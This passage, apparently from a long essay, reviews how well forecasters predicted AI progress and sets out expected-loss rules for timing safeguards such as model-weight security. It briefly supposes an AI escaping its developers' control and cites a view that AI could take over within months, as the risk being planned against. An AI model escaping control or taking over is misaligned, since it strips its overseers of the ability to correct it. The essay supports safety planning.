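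The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain these errors. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

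An older contest had a similar result. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best score an AI model would reach on the MATH benchmark a year later. Forecasters expected about 13%, and the best model scored about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

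People who expected fast progress have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the 2025 forecasts of 421 survey respondents. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, far earlier than most researchers expect. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
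|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
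| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The maths and machine-learning forecasts were almost exact. The hacking and computer-use forecasts were too low, and only the software forecast was too high. Some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72%, which made those two scores easier to forecast. Still, the group did not generally overestimate test scores, even though almost anyone in 2025 would have called it overexcited.

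### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest miss concerned original mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the results of a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a famous open maths problem was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, an OpenAI system seems to have solved one of them, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

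Other forecasts were less far off. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), with a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The AI had to work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof. LEAP's question was looser because it also counted substantial help to human mathematicians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave it 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%, according to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

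LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses the word "expert" broadly. The 277 experts who responded were 63 computer scientists, 57 people who worked in industry, and 157 economists and staff of policy think tanks.

Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called that forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast is weak evidence that Schmidt has a better method, but it shows that someone could hold the right view at the time.

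### Why forecasters were too slow

In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. With exponential growth, though, a small change in the rate makes a large difference. Over 18 months, the length of task that a model can complete grows 6-fold if it doubles every seven months and 23-fold if it doubles every four. A forecaster who splits the difference, at 5.5 months, expects about tenfold growth, which is less than half the growth on the faster trend. Splitting the difference was reasonable given the evidence in early 2025, but it became a mistake for anyone who kept doing it as new models stayed on the faster trend.

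Todd also misread small gains on hard tests. When scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who adds two points every six months expects 10% after another 18 months, while someone who doubles the score every six months expects 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%. Some people who overestimated SWE-bench Verified had reasoned that scores climb fast once they reach the steep middle of the curve, but the climb stopped at 81%.

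The pull of old averages shows up in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports LEAP's answers from April and May 2026. When the survey began, the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median answers were:

| Group | Task length at the end of 2026 | Year when AI can do eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
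| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months for the rest of 2026, which is the average since 2019 and slower than the recent trend. The doubling time would then have to lengthen to at least 29 months for the figure to reach eight hours only in 2030. The two medians may come from different people, and tests of such long tasks are hard to build, but the answers still imply a sharp slowdown that had not begun. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which almost met the forecasts for the end of December. By then, the superforecasters were slightly less cautious than the experts, so the ranking of groups in the 2022 tournament may not last.

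Superforecasters may have brought to AI a habit of expecting little change, which works well for predicting wars and treaties but poorly for a quantity that doubles several times a year. In the 2022 tournament, individuals failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, though that rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Individuals also did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

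Forecasters sometimes misjudged AI companies' behavior rather than the technology. Epoch AI found that many people expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on the hacking test because they would attract scrutiny.

### Predictions that came too soon

For most of AI's history, forecasters usually erred by expecting too much. Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that by 2000 a computer could pass for human with about 30% of judges. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, predicted that a small group could make significant advances in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that predicted dates for human-level AI were scattered and did not converge over time, and that experts' predictions were no better than those of non-experts.

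Expertise can be a poor guide to which AI forecasts to believe. The Dartmouth workshop's forecast would have looked like the most reliable one available at the time, because the people making it knew the subject best. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who quarrelled with the whole field, turned out to be far closer to the truth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record is mixed. Volunteers who checked his predictions from 1999 found them surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

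Forecasts made from 1950 to 2010 tended to be too early, which suggests moving dates later, but those made since 2021 have tended to be too late, which suggests moving them earlier. Turing and the Dartmouth group had no series of measurements to extend, so they relied on judgement about discoveries that nobody had made. Today's forecasters can extend a measured trend when they predict a test score, and the recent record is the better guide for those predictions. When they predict AGI, they still have to judge how much is missing, as the Dartmouth group did.

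Company leaders have also set dates that came too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 five had come due and only one had come true, the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the failures were dates for 2025:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human.
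- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

The remaining failure was the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

One success in five looks much worse than Todd's finding that leaders were slightly too optimistic, mainly because the ledger marks each prediction as right or wrong on its date. An event that happens six months late counts as a failure, just like one that never happens. The ledger also consists of predictions chosen for being attention-grabbing, and these tend to be extreme. A person deciding when to have a safeguard ready learns more from how late events were than from how many missed their date. The leaders' boldest prediction, which according to Wladawsky-Berger is human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, is still unresolved.

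#### The pace of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to check because it gives events and numbers month by month, and its authors measure how fast real events are following the same path. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and at 50% everything takes twice as long as in the scenario. For example, the leading company's value in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

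AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software skills, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction, whereas a plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them are about computing power and most of those were on schedule.

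In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the figure to between 70% and 90%, meaning that something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 13 to 17 in reality. Part of the rise may come from a change in what the group counts, since it dropped its old predictions about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. By November, though, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance.

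Some of the scenario's political and social predictions were less accurate. By August 2026, China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority, and leading American companies were less secure than predicted. The largest numerical error was about public attention, which had not increased in the survey the group chose to measure it. An outsider's count, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, was more favorable. In April 2026, it listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or too early to test, so they should not be counted as failures.

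A delay of a few months per year is a good result for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction. The scenario also matched events better than nearly all the cautious forecasts for the same period.

### Revenue, jobs and output

AI companies' sales have beaten most forecasts. The 421 people in the 2025 survey expected sales to double or triple in a year, but sales grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI concluded that misreading the question or starting from an outdated figure could explain only part of the gap. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. More optimistic forecasts can also miss, and Todd's own forecast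 of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Effects on the wider economy have so far been small, as most forecasters expected. Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives predicted that productivity would rise by 1.4% and employment would fall by 0.7% over the next three years.

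AI sales can set records while economic statistics stay flat, because sales of $100 billion are only about a thousandth of the world economy and the executives who used AI averaged 1.5 hours a week. AI use has still spread faster than expected. Most LEAP members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

People who follow AI closely have tended to overestimate how much everyone else cares about it. The 421 forecasters expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem to quintuple, but it rose by about half. *AI 2027* made a similar error about public attention. These errors matter for safety plans that depend on public alarm.

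The same forecasters underestimated one danger. They gave a 30% chance that in 2025 OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of how much its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, which seems right, but had also doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training. Three-quarters of the group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%, so even worried people can be too cautious, in the forecaster's sense, about a particular risk.

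### How far to correct a new forecast

The evidence supports removing deliberate caution from short-term forecasts of AI skills. A forecaster can start by extending the recent trend, without averaging it with an older, slower one, and should then give real weight to both faster and slower progress. Combining several people's forecasts also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did not beat simple trend extension.

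The record does not support a fixed correction, such as halving every predicted wait. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 seem to have overestimated the wait for a famous maths proof by a factor of about 17, while the 421 forecasters were almost exact about FrontierMath. Halving the predicted waits would have left the researchers' forecast far too late and made the forecasters' far too early. A forecast that already extends the current trend may need no correction. Todd had fixed the errors about trends and small gains by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards.

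When company leaders predict a date, Todd's experience suggests allowing up to three times as long as they say. This rule is for predictions about the next year or so, and nobody has tested it on anything as large as human-level AI.

Cautious forecasts about employment and GDP have been accurate, so a forecaster who underestimated progress on a maths benchmark has no reason to bring forward a forecast of mass unemployment by the same amount. But this record covers only a few years, when AI did a small share of work, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

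### From test scores to the date of AGI

LEAP's most recently published date for AGI is much later than the AI companies' dates. In results the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. LEAP uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

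The 2050 date is also conditional. Panel members first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened. The median probability was 80%, so someone who held exactly the median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Asking forecasters what a panel will agree on makes their forecasts possible to score but harder to interpret. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal objected that people may misread LEAP questions of this kind, and that the answers mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel's judgement. LEAP's organisers changed the wording of their report but said its main findings stood. The objection also applies to the AGI question, since a panel could take years to agree that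 AGI had arrived.

The LEAP panel underestimated progress in maths and programming, but this is a weak reason to move its date earlier, because accuracy about the near future has so far been a poor guide to who is right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

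Two people can agree about test scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expected it to take decades. An important part of their disagreement was whether benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards AGI, which even a perfect forecast of next year's scores would not settle. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

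No forecast of AGI has yet come true, so nobody can calibrate a method against one. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters' recent revisions have not helped much either. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, most of the well-known forecasters it follows moved their AGI dates later during 2025, but every one who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who reverse direction within months are probably reacting to the latest models more than relying on a settled view of what AGI requires.

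LEAP's forecast of 2050 should still move somewhat earlier, because the panel's answers about task length depend on a slowdown that has not appeared. Anyone who expects AGI late because of the same slowdown should give more probability to early dates. The view that AGI will come late even at the current pace, because tests leave out most of what a job involves, has not yet been proved wrong.

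## Choosing a date to be ready by

A planner with a forecast still has to decide when each safeguard must be working. The forecast's median date is a poor default, because a safeguard finished then has a 50% chance of coming too late. How far ahead of the median to aim depends on how bad it would be to finish too late compared with finishing too early.

Most of the examples below use a distribution that Kokotajlo gave in early 2026 for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord splits it by American presidential terms. The distribution gives such an AI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037, with the other 24% later. The 10th percentile is in 2027, the median in 2030 and the 90th percentile some time after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, so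 these numbers illustrate the method rather than his current view.

### Costs that grow every year

Suppose each year that a safeguard is late causes a loss u, for underpreparation, and each year that it is ready before anyone needs it causes a loss o, for overpreparation. In a late year, criminals might be able to misuse a dangerous model, while an early year might mean paying salaries and slowing work for a protection that nobody needs yet.

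To find the best date, consider putting it off by one more year. Call F the probability that AI will have arrived by the date in question. If AI has arrived, the extra year of delay costs u, and if it has not, the delay saves o. Putting the date off is worthwhile while the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, so the best date is where the two are equal:

u × F = o × (1 − F), and therefore F = o ÷ (u + o)

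The planner should be ready by the date at which the cumulative probability of arrival reaches o/(u + o), where u is the loss from each year of being ready too late and o is the loss from each year of being ready too early. If the two losses are equal, that date is the median of the forecast. If a year late is nine times as bad as a year early, it is the 10th percentile. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

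Ord's own distribution is for transformative AI, which by his definition must also be powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between three and a hundred years after early 2026. The table shows the rule applied to both distributions.

| Cost of a year late | Be ready at | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
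| Nine times a year early | 10th percentile | 2027 | 2029 |
| Four times a year early | 20th percentile | Early 2028 | About 2031 |
| Same as a year early | Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| One-ninth of a year early | 90th percentile | After 2050 | About 2126 |

The two forecasts' medians are eight years apart, but their 10th percentiles are only two years apart. The comparison is rough because the forecasts are for different milestones. Still, a planner who thinks being ready too late is much worse than being ready too early can choose a date without first deciding which median is right.

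Nobody knows u and o precisely, but at the cautious end their exact ratio has little effect on the target date. Raising the ratio from nine to one to nineteen to one moves the target from the 10th percentile to the 5th, which is less than a year earlier on Kokotajlo's distribution. Being wrong about which of the two is larger matters far more.

The choice is harder if AI may never arrive. A safeguard finished early could then cost o every year for ever, so there is no finite total to minimise. Comparing one year with the next still works, but the forecast may never reach the required probability. A planner who shares the LEAP experts' 80% odds of AGI by 2100, and whose costs justify waiting until arrival is 90% likely, would not build the safeguard this century. Cautious planners can mostly ignore this problem. Suppose a planner wants the safeguard ready by the time the chance of arrival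 reaches 10%, and there is a 20% chance that AI never arrives. In a forecast that assumes AI does arrive, the planner would use the date for 12.5% instead of 10%, which is only slightly later.

### A loss that happens once

The rule above assumes that damage builds up steadily, but some losses happen all at once. If an AI escapes its developers' control and nobody can regain it, a safeguard that comes a week later is as useless as one that comes ten years later. Let K be this loss and o again be the yearly cost of having the safeguard ready early.

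Suppose AI has not arrived and the planner considers waiting one more year. Waiting saves o but loses K if AI arrives during that year. Let h be the probability that AI arrives that year given that it has not arrived earlier. This can be much higher than that year's probability in the original forecast. Waiting is worthwhile while K × h is less than o, so the planner should be ready when h first rises above o/K.

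In Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance for January 2029 to January 2033 is 35%. But if AI has not arrived by January 2029, only 72% of the distribution is left, and 35 out of 72 is almost half. The same calculation for each period gives these yearly averages:

| Period | Share of the distribution | Yearly chance if AI has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 11% |
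| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 6% or less |

If the loss equals a hundred years of upkeep, o/K is 1%. The yearly chance was above that from the start, so the safeguard should be ready as soon as possible. If the loss equals eight years of upkeep, o/K is 12.5%, and the safeguard should be ready by January 2029. If the loss equals five years of upkeep, the yearly chance never reaches the required 20%, and the safeguard is not worth having. For anything like human extinction, o/K is so small that the safeguard should always be ready as soon as possible, so the formula is only informative for smaller losses or very expensive safeguards.

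The rule can also go wrong when the yearly chance rises and then falls, as it does here. For the loss worth eight years of upkeep, suppose the planner can switch the safeguard off in January 2033. Running it for the four years before then prevents the loss in 35% of cases, which is worth 2.8 years of upkeep. That is more than the average cost of about 2.1 years, which is below four because AI often arrives before or during that period. If the safeguard must instead run until AI comes, it prevents the loss in 72% of cases, which is worth 5.8 years of upkeep, but it costs about seven because AI might not come for decades. A planner who cannot switch the safeguard off early should compare its total cost with its total benefit before committing to the date the rule gives.

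Being late with some safeguards causes both an immediate loss and damage that grows afterwards. These add up, so the planner should be ready once K × h + u × F ÷ (1 − F) is more than o.

### From the finishing date to the starting date

The latest sensible starting date is the finishing date minus the lead time, which is the time from deciding to start until the safeguard works. For a safeguard with a five-year lead time, aiming for the 10th percentile means starting in 2022 on Kokotajlo's distribution and in 2024 on Ord's. Aiming for the median means starting in 2025 on Kokotajlo's and in 2033 on Ord's. Only 2033 is still ahead, so almost any planner who needs this safeguard should begin now.

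The more useful question is then how likely the safeguard is to be late. Work that starts in December 2026 finishes in December 2031. Kokotajlo's distribution rises by 35 percentage points between January 2029 and January 2033, or 8.75 points a year if the rise is even. Adding 2.9 years of that rise to the 28% for January 2029 gives about a 54% chance of being late. On Ord's distribution the chance is roughly 20%, because he thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years.

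The 54% is approximate. Kokotajlo's median is in 2030, but straight interpolation puts it in mid-2031, so his curve must climb faster early in the period. The true figure is therefore probably a little higher. But the distribution also included some chance of arrival during 2026, which did not happen. Removing as much as ten percentage points for that and rescaling the rest gives 49%. Neither correction changes the decision, and new evidence about AI can easily outweigh both. Shortening the work helps more than refining the estimate, since each year cut from the lead time lowers the chance of being late by about nine percentage points.

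People who plan for quantum computers do the same subtraction. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that large quantum computers would break the public-key encryption now in use, so organisations need to replace it before anyone builds one. In Mosca's inequality, X is how long information has to stay secret, Y is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and Z is the time until a quantum computer can break it. If X + Y is greater than Z, the organisation is already too late to protect everything. X counts because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists.

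Using a distribution for Z instead of a single number gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The International Risk Podcast's *Not If, But When* reports that Mosca put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 10% within five years and around 30% within ten. Suppose a hospital needs five years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay private for five years after that. The last records it sends under the old encryption must stay secret until year ten, so there is about a 30% chance that someone will be able to read them too soon. A hospital that counted only the replacement time would put the risk at 10%. Whether 30% is acceptable depends on the costs, which Mosca's inequality does not include.

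Many AI safeguards only have to work from the day AI arrives, but secrets need protection earlier, because research methods stolen from a company in 2030 may still help the thief build a dangerous AI in 2031. If such methods stay useful for a year, their protection has to be ready a year before the AI is. For a safeguard that takes five years to build and is begun in December 2026, that raises the chance of being too late from 54% to 62%.

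### Protecting model weights from states

A real safeguard with a published lead time is protection for model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions, and the owner cannot take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to Security Level 5 (SL5), which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

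RAND found that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and suggested that the measures needed might take about five years. Some of that time goes on construction. Thiergart and colleagues want data centres built to a standard based on the one for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. They also want security features inside AI chips. These features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while manufacturers are still designing the chips.

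Other measures are much quicker. RAND thought companies could take most of its urgent steps within about a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people use them. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a one-year measure begun in December 2026 has about a 17% chance of being late. RAND generally advises finishing one security level before paying for the next, but makes an exception for organisations that must move up several levels within a few years. It advises them to identify the slow measures at the higher levels and start them alongside the quick ones.

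On Kokotajlo's distribution, delay has already raised the chance of being late. A five-year effort begun in mid-2024, when RAND's report came out, would have had about a 32% chance, compared with 54% for one begun in December 2026.

Early work can shorten the lead time that remains. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025 that wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft deals first with the requirements that take longest, so that a company could then switch on full protection within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort lasting two to three years to develop the tools, whether or not anyone uses them all immediately. If such an effort began in December 2026 and kept to its schedule, the chance of it finishing too late would be between 27% and 36%,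 compared with 54% otherwise. But the schedule is a proposal, and Nevo expects the full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars.

Preparing the protection too early does less harm than switching it on too early, so each step needs its own date. Nevo, the RAND report's first author, argues that developing the tools does not by itself slow AI progress. Switching them on does slow people down, because it puts the most sensitive work on isolated networks where only approved code can run. If preparing a year early does one-ninth as much harm as preparing a year late, preparation should be complete by the 10th percentile of the arrival forecast, which falls in 2027. If switching on a year early does half as much harm as switching on a year late, the protection should be on by the time the chance of arrival reaches one in three, around August 2029. This only works if someone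 decides to switch it on at least six months earlier.

Companies may also choose a later date than is good for everyone else. Nevo points out that they bear only a fraction of the harm when an attacker compromises their systems. For example, a foreign state could plant a hidden weakness to use in a future war, and the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Suppose society loses nine times as much from each year a company is late as from each year it is early, but the company bears only a tenth of the loss from being late and all of the loss from being early. The company then loses 0.9 times as much from a year late as from a year early, and its best date moves from the 10th percentile to the 53rd. On Kokotajlo's distribution that is a delay of at least three years, even though the company and society use the same forecast. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company can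 fall behind if it pays for security and its rivals don't.

Five years is a rough estimate. The experts RAND interviewed agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, would be enough against any attacker. If so, the lead time is much shorter. Others thought no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case starting earlier would not help and a planner would need a different safeguard.

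### How unequal the costs are

The case for aiming at an early percentile depends on late preparation doing more harm than early preparation. Sarma and colleagues give the usual argument. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, safety could fail where lives depend on it, and governments could regulate in a panic or lose ground to countries with better plans. If it arrives in 2050 after preparation that began in the 2020s, the apparent cost is some early spending on skilled staff, monitoring and ways of testing AI, all of which would be useful anyway.

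They also give the case against putting too much weight on early arrival. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature or badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and barriers to openly shared models concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules can also block defensive uses of AI or discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so people give them less weight than a vivid disaster. As with Yudkowsky's stakes calculation, a large enough catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution.

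This is a good reason to estimate o separately for each safeguard. A laboratory that tests AI models has a small o and might be worth having even if AI is late, so it should be ready as soon as possible. A law that keeps small companies out of the market has a much larger o. If having it a year too early does half as much harm as lacking it for a year, the planner should aim to have it ready by the date when the chance that AI has arrived reaches one in three, instead of one in ten. The law may still take so long to prepare that someone should start drafting it now.

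The one-off-loss rule partly answers the objection that a large enough catastrophe can justify any precaution, as long as K is the loss that the safeguard would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as 10,000 years of a safeguard's upkeep. If the safeguard would lower the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point, K is worth 100 years of upkeep, and the planner should have the safeguard ready once the yearly chance of arrival passes 1%. If it would lower the chance by only a hundredth of a point, K is worth one year of upkeep, and the safeguard is not worth building. It is hard to estimate how much a safeguard helps, but a planner who skips the estimate can use a large enough catastrophe to justify any safeguard.

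Sarma and colleagues recommend looking first for measures that are useful whenever AI arrives. For security and dangerous capabilities, they write that policies "should assume the shorter of plausible timelines", because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building AI testing capacity too soon. They suggest that governments can help workers as job losses appear, but this still requires early preparation. Retraining programmes, better unemployment insurance and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate for and set up. A government that waits for mass unemployment before starting would leave people unprotected when they most need help.

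### When the forecast is in dispute

Both rules need a probability distribution, but forecasters disagree about it and keep changing their minds. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than do without AI ones. In November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote that this would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. METR had surprised them by estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This milestone differs from the one in the worked example, but anyone who accepts the November forecast should regard the example's dates as too late. If safeguards have to be ready before that milestone, even a one-year project begun in December 2026 would probably miss it.

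In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes several people who moved their dates earlier after METR's estimate, as well as many sceptics. The safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

One way to handle such disagreement is to average the distributions, and Ord thinks a planner could do a lot worse than mixing the views of leading forecasters. If we give equal weight to Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution and Ord's own, and ignore the difference in milestones, a five-year safeguard begun in December 2026 has about a 37% chance of being late. The forecaster who expects AI sooner has most of the influence on cautious dates. If one of two equally weighted forecasters gives AI a 20% chance of arriving by some date, the average is at least 10%, even if the other gives it no chance. The average of these two distributions therefore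 reaches its 10th percentile by early 2028 at the latest.

Ord warns in the Forethought essay against planning for whichever credible date one likes, which he expects many government ministers to do when told that experts disagree widely. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that outcome credible. Under the one-off-loss rule, the mayor should keep an evacuation plan ready unless doing so for a year costs more than a fifth of the loss it would prevent.

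Ord also warns against waiting for certainty. He thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until AI is already transforming the world, when there will be time only for hasty and blunt responses. Waiting for better evidence can still be sensible for a measure that takes a few weeks, but a measure that takes five years would need convincing evidence five years in advance. Forecasters whose dates move by a year or more within months cannot provide that.

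## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Each safeguard needs its own date, but a research community or a large funder can prepare for several arrival dates at once. The right amount of effort for each date depends on its probability and its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives then.

### The allocation rule

Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 20% chance, a middle date 50% and a late date 30%. Suppose also that, if the same amount has already been spent on each, an extra pound spent preparing for early arrival does three times as much good as one spent preparing for late arrival, and an extra pound spent preparing for the middle date does twice as much good as one spent preparing for late arrival.

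If the hundredth million did as much good as the first, the funder should put everything into the middle date, which has the highest product of probability and leverage. Usually, though, the best projects get money first and later ones achieve less. A common way to model this is to assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. If each scenario has probability p, leverage L and a share x of the budget, the funder then wants to maximize the sum of p × L × log x across scenarios.

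A little extra money adds p × L ÷ x in each scenario. If that figure is higher in one scenario than in another, the funder gains by moving money there, so the best division makes it equal everywhere:

share of the budget = p × L ÷ (total of p × L for all scenarios)

| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 3 | 0.6 | 32% |
| Middle | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 53% |
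| Late | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 16% |

Early arrival gets almost a third of the budget with only a one-in-five chance of happening.

The answer changes if returns diminish at a different rate. If they diminish more slowly, so that four times the effort does twice the good, the shares follow the squares of the products and become 25%, 69% and 6%. If they diminish faster, so that each doubling of effort halves what is left to gain, the shares follow the square roots and become 33%, 43% and 24%. The sooner a funder expects good projects to run out, therefore, the more evenly they should spread money across the scenarios.

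These shares are for everyone's effort combined. If other people have already split their effort 50%, 40% and 10%, an extra pound does the most good if spent on late arrival, even though late arrival should get the smallest share overall. A small donor should fund whichever scenario is furthest below its ideal share instead of copying the ideal split. A funder who gave early arrival a leverage of 3 because few people work on it should not then add more money for the same reason, since that would count neglect twice.

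### Two early papers on timing

In 2014, Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that most research on specific dangers should wait. An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or its future prospects. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might then find out that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

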